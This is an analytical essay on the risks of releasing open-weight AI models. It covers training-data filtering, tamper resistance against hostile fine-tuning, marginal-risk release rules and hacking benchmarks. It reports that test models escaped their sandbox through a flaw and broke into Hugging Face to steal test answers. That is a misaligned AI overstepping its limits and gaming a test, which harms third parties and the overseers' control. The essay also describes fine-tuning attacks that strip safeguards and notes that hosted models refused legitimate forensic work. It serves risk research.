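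*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) presents the limit on cybersecurity data as a way to reduce both cyberattacks and harmful biological research. The biological claim needs separate support, because leaving out texts on penetration testing does not make a model worse at biology. Unless Tencent also filtered biological texts, that claim is an ordinary inability argument, and it depends on how hard the testers tried to get dangerous help and whether they fine-tuned the model first. Hy4 is also the first model in its series to understand images, so a user could show it a failed experiment instead of describing it.

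Tencent had already released a 770-billion-parameter preview of Hy4, which it announced on 28 August (Tencent, 2026). If Tencent had not yet filtered the preview's training data, an attacker could use the preview instead, and the filter would only limit the dangerous skills that the final version added. The preview could also help test the filter, because if the final version improved much less at hacking than at general programming, that would suggest the filter had worked.

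Both companies may have had legal reasons for caution. In the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The proposal was still a draft, and Reuters did not report how it would treat published weights. But people abroad can download an open-weight model, so a developer could reasonably worry that the rules would apply to releasing one.

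### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best evidence for removing dangerous knowledge comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper that Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in August 2025, tested whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be hard to teach later. The work went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers searched the training data for documents containing terms linked to biological threats.
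2. A text classifier, a smaller model trained to sort documents, examined the flagged documents and picked out those to remove. This kept more of the ordinary biology than deleting every flagged document would have. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.
3. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the full data.
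4. They tested the models on questions about hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects.
5. They played the attacker and fine-tuned the filtered models on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a step is one round of adjusting the weights.)
6. They gave the filtered models the missing information in the prompt.

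Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning well. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper estimated that the improvement in tamper resistance was about ten times that of earlier methods applied after pretraining. The best of those methods usually fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

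The last step exposed the main weakness of filtering. The filtered models had not memorised the dangerous information, but they could use it when it was included in their input, because filtering had not removed their ability to read and reason. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for several books, so its users have room to supply what it lacks. Filtering therefore protects most when the missing information is hard to find, or when a novice would not know what to look for.

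OpenAI had seen no visible effect from halving its biology datasets for gpt-oss, but O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the texts on the subject they targeted.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested models far smaller than K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters. The 300 million tokens of hostile training were about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion tokens on which the researchers had trained each model, so a well-funded attacker could use more. Casper called the work a proof of concept and said that it is very hard to filter data at scale without missing dangerous documents or deleting harmless ones.

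*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a January 2026 paper by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, gives some reason to think the method works at larger scale. They removed medical knowledge from language models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens harmed other skills less than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. However, their models were small by 2026 standards, and medicine, like biology, requires a model to know a lot of facts.

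### Earlier claims of tamper resistance

Researchers have been too optimistic about tamper resistance before. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues, December 2024) re-examined two methods of training a model so that fine-tuning would not undo its safeguards. Both methods had looked durable in their original tests, but Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the tests, sometimes only a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a training run), could make the protection fail. They concluded that such tests easily mislead people, and that researchers should limit their claims to the attackers and attacks they have considered.

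Both methods that Qi and colleagues examined tried to protect a model that had already learned the dangerous material. Filtering leaves less to recover, which is a good reason to expect its protection to last longer. But the same caution applies to the figure of 10,000 steps, which describes the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. An attacker with better data or a better training method might need fewer.

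Kaunismaa and colleagues improved open models' abilities in hazardous chemistry by fine-tuning them on a safeguarded model's answers, which suggests that better data could come from such models. Their open models had not been through this kind of filtering, so the result cannot be applied directly. Still, an attacker may not need to find the deleted documents, because another AI model may be able to supply some of the information they contained.

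### Whether hacking can be removed like biology

Much dangerous biology knowledge consists of uncommon facts in recognisable documents, which a filter can target. Hacking depends more on reading code closely, understanding how programs use memory, operating tools and persisting after failure, all of which a developer wants in a coding model. Moonshot kept the data that teaches these skills, and K3.1 Pro still became far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws.

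There are at least three possible reasons. General programming skill may carry over to hacking, since the work is similar. Moonshot's filter may have missed security material that was not labelled as such. Or K3.1 Pro may have inherited its knowledge of security from K3, because Moonshot started from K3 and cut data only from the later stages of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data from the start of training, so their results would be weak evidence of how durable Moonshot's cuts are even if they had studied hacking instead of biology.

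Hacking is probably also easier to reteach than laboratory procedures, because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works and reward the model if it does. Checking a laboratory procedure takes an expert or an experiment that may last weeks.

Attempts to train open-weight models in hacking have had mixed results. Li and colleagues improved Qwen models' scores on hacking exercises by about as much as Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score on a different test. OpenAI's fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at such exercises. That result suggests that hacking skill is hard to add, which would favour Moonshot. But it also suggests that leaving out security exercises should not remove much skill from a model that is already good at solving problems, since including them adds little.

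Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro stayed behind the best proprietary models and that hacking capability should spread gradually, so it could reply that it never claimed the model was unable to hack. Gradual release has some value because it gives people time to fix their software before the strongest tools are public. Cutting the data also made the model somewhat weaker, and unlike a server-side filter, this limit remains when people download the weights. These are good reasons to cut the data, but they are not enough to justify the release, because a model that solves 81% of such tasks still has the dangerous skill. Moonshot's case for publishing K3.1 Pro is therefore still mostly a marginal-risk argument, and cutting the data only slightly reduces the added risk.

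### What defenders lose

The subjects that Tencent filtered out are also part of ordinary defensive security work. Analysts reverse-engineer malware to learn what it does. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Programmers sometimes write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. A model without these skills is less useful to all of them.

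Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argued that closed models are not inherently safer, citing the break-in at Hugging Face, where a Chinese open-weight model helped in the response. If such help counts as a benefit of open weights, filtering could reduce that benefit, because people investigating an intrusion need a model with knowledge of how intrusions work.

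Moonshot argued that open weights help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. But the better Moonshot's removal of dangerous skills works, the less the model can help with such reviews, and if the removal hardly works, attackers keep nearly all of the benefit too. Moonshot could avoid this problem only by removing skills that attackers need much more than defenders do. Writing a working exploit may be one, because a defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. Finding the flaw is useful to both, and Tencent chose to keep that skill.

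Removing dangerous skills may also hold back the wrong people. A criminal group with money and expertise can retrain a filtered model to restore those skills, while a hospital's two-person security team probably will not. If the removal is easy to reverse, it would mainly hold back defenders and casual attackers. It could still be worthwhile because casual attackers are numerous, but it does not help much against the groups most likely to cause a catastrophe.

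A developer could reduce the harm that filtering does to defenders by publishing the filtered model and hosting the unfiltered one for security teams it has vetted. Moonshot already has a version of K3.1 Pro that it trained without the filtering. Vetted access would suit large companies better than the small organisations that Moonshot says open weights can help. Those small organisations would also have to trust Moonshot with their code.

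### Evidence that a removal lasts

The most useful number would be the cost of undoing the removal. Let U be the score of the unfiltered model on a dangerous task, and let F(c) be the score of the filtered model after an attacker has spent an amount c on improving it. Then

cost of undoing the removal = the smallest c for which F(c) is at least U

Moonshot has reported that U is 90.5% and F(0) is 81.0%. To find out how quickly the score recovers, it would have to fine-tune the published model with increasing budgets, using several methods and random seeds. If restoring the score cost $20,000 (an invented figure), the removal would stop a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

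The developer should also repeat the tests with the missing information in the prompt and with web search on. If the model regains the skill through web search, the removal protects against very little even if it withstands fine-tuning, at least when the information is public. For hacking, the tests need many more than 21 tasks, and some should be hard enough that the unfiltered model often fails. Otherwise the developer cannot tell a real loss of skill from chance, or may miss a loss because both models score near the maximum.

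Outsiders can do part of this work on K3.1 Pro because they have the weights. They can measure how easily its score rises, but they cannot compare it with the unfiltered version. Moonshot could give that version to testers such as UK AISI and CAISI without publishing it. They could also run both versions on defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in old software, to learn whether the filtering hindered attackers more than defenders.

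## Whether small additions to risk stay small over many releases

Moonshot justifies publishing K3.1 Pro mostly by arguing that the model adds little to what people can already use. Later developers may be able to argue the same, and each could be right about its own model while the total danger from open weights keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning in the paper that OpenAI used to support the release of gpt-oss.

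In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss was "based on a moving target", because the models OpenAI used for comparison keep improving. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, but it does not apply to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which is measured against the tools of 2021 and was the main basis of the company's argument. They also object that OpenAI relied on an internal framework without outside oversight, which is true of both the comparison and the threshold.

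### A rule that every release can pass

Kapoor and colleagues proposed the marginal-risk framework to judge particular claims about misuse. Using it as a standing rule for releases creates a new problem, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose every developer follows this rule: publish a model's weights only if it scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. Suppose also that a model scoring 70 or more would let a novice cause a catastrophe, and that the best open-weight model scores 48. (All these numbers are invented.) The next five releases might look like this:

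| Release | Best open-weight model so far | New model | Increase | Passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 52 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 52 | 56 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 61 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 61 | 66 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 66 | 71 | 5 | Yes |

The fifth model is past the danger threshold, although a developer that went from 48 to 71 in a single release would have broken the rule by 18 points. In general,

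best score after n releases ≤ starting score + n × allowed increase

A tighter rule only slows this down. If it allowed one point instead of five, the series could still reach 70 after 22 releases.

The rule would work better if developers stated it in terms of expected harm instead of test scores. If models become much more dangerous at a score of 70, going from 66 to 71 adds a lot of harm, and an accurate estimate would show it. But if harm grows gradually, each step can still look small. Developers also rarely have estimates of harm, and most of their published comparisons use test scores.

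Real open-weight models have improved in steps of about this size. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which each of these models scored higher than the one before:

| Open-weight model | Released | Index score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
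| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

The confidence intervals of the first and last models do not overlap, but those of neighbouring models do, so someone who compared each release only with the previous one could have reported no clear difference every time. Kimi K2.6 also scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5, at 150.0. The index measures general capability, so this is not evidence that K2.6 could help someone make a weapon. But in less than a year, small steps were enough to pass a model that OpenAI thought needed extra safeguards.

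In hacking, a fairly modest improvement from one model to the next has already brought a new ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, scored 24%, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. They also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

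The best hosted models reached step 28.5 on average, so Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier. A developer who looked only at that gap would miss that people could now download a model able to finish such an attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies.

### Which models belong in the baseline

An open-weight model can be riskier than an equally capable hosted one, though developers may be tempted to include hosted models in a baseline because they are usually the strongest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards, while Anthropic can still restrict or withdraw Opus 4.6.

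R Street's *Model Panic* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about hacking, and that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later. A developer that used Mythos 5 as its baseline that week would have compared a permanent release with a model the public could not use.

Leaving hosted models out of the comparison entirely would also be wrong, because some attackers get past safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that access through an API is not automatically secure. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from a hosted model while its safeguards are on.

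Other open-weight models belong in the baseline, but their developers may never have assessed them. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under the five-point rule, this gives the least careful developer the most influence. Suppose somebody ignores the rule after the second release in the example, when the best model scores 56, and publishes a model that scores 71. The limit for everyone else then rises from 61 to 76, and careful developers can truthfully say that a very dangerous model adds little risk.

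Planned releases are harder to classify. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). DeepSeek had published V4 Pro 0813 the day before. Concordia AI later compared DeepSeek's model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but nobody could download GLM-5.3 on the day V4 Pro 0813 was released, so it could not have been part of the baseline then.

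The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected the coming release to significantly accelerate attacks. A rival developer could have cited that planned release to argue that its own would make little difference. But plans change, and two developers could each justify a release by citing the other's plan before either had published anything.

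### The reported match between GLM-5.2 and Mythos

A baseline can also be wrong because people overestimate a model that is already public. In June 2026, reports spread that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's best models at cybersecurity. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models on investigation and vulnerability-discovery benchmarks.

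The comparison with Mythos seems to come from the title of Semgrep's post, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), but Semgrep did not test Mythos. It tested how well models find one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user someone else's data because it fails to check who is asking. On a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct, GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored between 28% and 37%, depending on which model it used. Semgrep warned that these results came from one task, one dataset and one run.

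Semgrep did test Mythos two months later, in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), and GLM-5.2 came out slightly ahead. CAISI's tests gave a very different picture. The scores are in per cent, and CAISI used an early version called Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: known access flaws found | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Semgrep: reports that were correct | 82.6 | 80.0 |
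| CAISI: ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| CAISI: capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3 | 65.6 |

Semgrep's test contained 144 real flaws, so GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos amounts to about three. Unlike GLM-5.2, Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. These differences could easily matter more than a three-flaw lead, since another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three sets of supporting software as with the worst.

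CAISI's tests are more relevant to the danger because they cover exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model did well on short technical tasks but completed none of the company's long attack scenarios. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* also concluded that the public results do not prove that the model matches Mythos across offensive work.

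A developer that believed the mistaken reports could have released a model that matched Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench and said that it added no risk, even though GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the same tests.

### How far open models trail

Developers often say that their open-weight models are behind the frontier, and several groups have measured the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises estimates for both hacking and general capability.

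| Who measured | When | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 releases | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates from AISI and Epoch AI show no clear trend when taken together. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range, and the two groups used different tests. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried to draw out their full abilities.

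Even a constant lag gives no lasting protection. If developers may release any model six months behind the frontier, they may release whatever hosted models could do six months ago, however dangerous. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At a lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would reach that level in October or November, though AISI cautioned that its measurements could not be used to predict whether they would.

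### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer can reply that withholding its own model would change little, because others will publish anyway. This is often true, with Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all releasing open-weight models in 2026. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was too late to keep AI's offensive skills out of the wrong hands. Lambert similarly argues that if American companies stopped building the best open models, another country would become the centre of the technology.

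How much restraint achieves depends on how soon a rival would publish, and how certain that is. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of expected harm a month for 24 months. There is an 80% chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after four months, and a second such model adds no further harm. (These numbers are invented.) Then

harm prevented by withholding = 4 × 10 + 20% × 20 × 10 = 80 units

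The model's total harm would be 240 units, so withholding prevents a third of it. The rival greatly weakens the case for restraint but doesn't eliminate it. A developer that treated the rival's release as certain and immediate would conclude that withholding prevents no harm.

Those four months also give people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if hosted models were under control and open ones were not, a lead of about six months would leave time for warnings and planning. It considers misuse by people the more troubling risk. AISI also describes the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare.

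The first developer to publish also cannot use this reply. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it could not say that attackers already had an open model that good at hacking, because GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker. If all six developers say that the others will publish anyway, each may be right about its own choice, but together they cause the outcome that each calls inevitable. An agreement between them could therefore prevent much more harm than any one company could by acting alone.

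### Expensive hardware and earlier false alarms

In April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert set out a fuller defence in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that an attacker would need more than the weights. Running a model with 8 trillion parameters, his rough guess at the size of Mythos, might take about 100 Nvidia H100 processors, together costing $10,000 a day, and software that gives the model suitable tools. He wrote that releasing such a model's weights would help the best attackers but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

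This is a good argument about teenagers, but a successful criminal group can afford $10,000 a day. The hardware needed has also turned out to be smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking in October, and that the model has 320 billion parameters. That is one twenty-fifth of the size Lambert had in mind.

AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. These estimates use the developers' own prices for hosted access, so an attacker who wanted privacy would also have to pay for hardware. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the update.

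Lambert also recalled that people had called open weights extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the fear had passed both times. Those episodes are a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, but they are also what one would expect if open models were gradually approaching a dangerous level. In the invented example, warnings about the first four releases would have been wrong, but the fifth would still have been dangerous.

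Lambert was less certain about Mythos than about the earlier cases. He conceded that hacking might be a red line beyond which publishing weights becomes "morally grey", and wanted researchers to measure whether open models were keeping up in cybersecurity. AISI and Epoch AI have since found them about half a year behind. Lambert had expected the best open models to fall further behind in general, though he was more optimistic about coding. He also asked how much of the world's important software could be repaired during the months when only defenders had access to Mythos, and the answer would matter more than the length of the lag.

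### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known example of open weights helping defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its usual filters. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

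Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the logs to hosted models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

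Hugging Face used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, although Xinhua had reported that OpenAI did. Hugging Face said it used the model for forensic analysis after its monitoring had detected the break-in. It did not credit the model with stopping the attack, although the headline of Wei's article suggested that it did.

This is good evidence that open weights can help when hosted models refuse legitimate work. It is weaker evidence for publishing a model that is better at attacking, because Hugging Face mainly needed a capable model that would read the logs. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. That solves the refusals, but defenders must still send sensitive data to a provider, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. Hugging Face advised others to have a model ready on their own machines, and added that its experience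 was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The law firm Mishcon de Reya saw the break-in as evidence against keeping advanced models closed, since closed weights had not prevented it. Keeping weights private does not protect anyone from the developer's own mistakes. But OpenAI's models carried out the break-in with reduced refusals, and anyone who downloaded an equally capable model could reduce its refusals on purpose.

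Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's Firefox result supports Papadatos on speed, since the attacks worked before users had received the fix. Both men could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has its own machines and AI specialists and most hospitals do not.

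### Benefits are marginal too

Open weights also help research, including some of AISI's own safety work. This could justify even a harmful release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people by 0.1 percentage points, or 20,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks that humans may lose control of far more capable AI, and that many more people would die as a result, could still favour the release if the research it allowed made loss of control slightly less likely.

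The argument depends heavily on how much outside research reduces the later danger, which nobody can estimate well. AI companies could weaken it by giving safety researchers similar access to hosted models. It would not hold for open models that could greatly speed up AI research, or keep themselves running and spread without human help, because releasing them would add to the danger of losing control.

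A developer that compares its model's risks with those of existing models should compare the benefits too. If the model adds little danger because a similar one is already public, it probably adds little to research and defence for the same reason. Hugging Face could analyse its logs with GLM-5.2, so a slightly better model would have helped it only slightly more. A developer that counts all the benefits of its model but only the added risk will make almost any release look worthwhile.

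### Caps, fixed dates and staged releases

There are several ways to stop a series of small steps from reaching a dangerous level. This is how three of them would have affected the five invented releases, compared with the original rule:

| Rule | Highest score allowed | First release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five points above the best open-weight model | Rises with each release | None |
| Absolute cap, five points below the danger threshold | 65 | Release 4, at 66 |
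| Ten points above the best open-weight model on a fixed date | 58 | Release 3, at 61 |
| Staged release with no cap | No limit | None, but each comes later |

An absolute cap deals with the problem most directly, but developers have to know roughly where the danger begins and how well their tests measure it. A cap also prevents little harm if it blocks a model that scores 72 when someone else has already published one that scores 75. OpenAI's policy allows for such cases by letting the company relax its requirements under certain conditions. To keep these exceptions from letting risk build up again, a developer could allow itself to match the other model but never exceed it. The extra model might still add some risk if it were cheaper or easier to run.

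A fixed-date baseline is also a cap, since ten points above a starting score of 48 is always 58. Its advantage is that developers can test a new model against an old one without first agreeing on what level would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI does something similar when it compares the biological help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. But it gets harder over time to recreate what people could do with those tools. Society's defences also change, and a 2021 baseline might be too strict once companies screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. That would be a good reason to update the baseline, but the release of another dangerous model would not. DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, move whenever the strongest models change.

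Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which more advanced models must meet stricter conditions before release. For some future models, they suggest giving the weights only to verified users with approved purposes, much as institutions restrict access to medical databases. They accept that this would need careful design. Such restrictions are difficult to maintain, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked after it had limited access to approved researchers.

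Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a simpler version of this idea. Its two weeks of testing were enough to find some problems and warn some defenders, but they were short compared with the months-long lag between hosted and open models. Outsiders were still learning what the model could do about two months after the weights came out, when Epoch AI published its Firefox results. A longer review would catch more, but it can limit the danger only if the developer decides beforehand which results would lead it to withhold the weights.
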